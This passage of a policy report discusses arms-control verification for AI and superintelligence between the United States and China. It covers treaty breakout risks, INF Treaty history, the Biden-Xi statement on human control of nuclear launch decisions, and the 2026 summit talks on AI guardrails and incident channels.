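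A state could still end up worse off if it relied on the agreement and neglected its defences, for example by no longer building decoys or by letting its best AI researchers leave. It would also need to react quickly once it found a violation, and governments have a poor record of this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit the weapons they most need, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep a treaty alive. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. Five years might be a tolerable delay when the violation involves a missile, but it would be far too long to wait if a state were building superintelligence.

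Breakout in AI also differs from breakout in weapons. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike would still take years to prepare, and much of the work would involve launching satellites and building interceptors. Limits on these would give the other side a second warning even if inspectors missed a secret AI project. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest against an agreement that relies on AI limits alone, especially if a superintelligence could use software alone to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

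### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement appeared in both governments' written accounts of their meeting, but it was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call it an agreement, only a sign that the two countries had the same intent.

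The sentence covers very little of what could threaten a deterrent, and does not restrict AI that searches for submarines, interprets warnings or breaks into command networks. Chris McGuire, another former American official, thinks AI will be very useful in early warning and says people often misreport the commitment as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. Checking even the narrow promise would require each country to show how its launch system works, which is information an attacker would want.

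The 2026 talks covered more of AI but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but did not describe any. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

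None of this limits AI development or protects either side's ability to retaliate. An incident channel could still help if a data centre failed during a crisis and each government suspected the other. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the two countries could also share safety techniques without inspecting each other. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them.

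Baker found that every strong system of nuclear inspection grew out of a weaker one. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles and 24 years before the INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's missile bases. If forecasts of superintelligence within a few years are right, Washington and Beijing will have much less time to develop strong inspections for AI.
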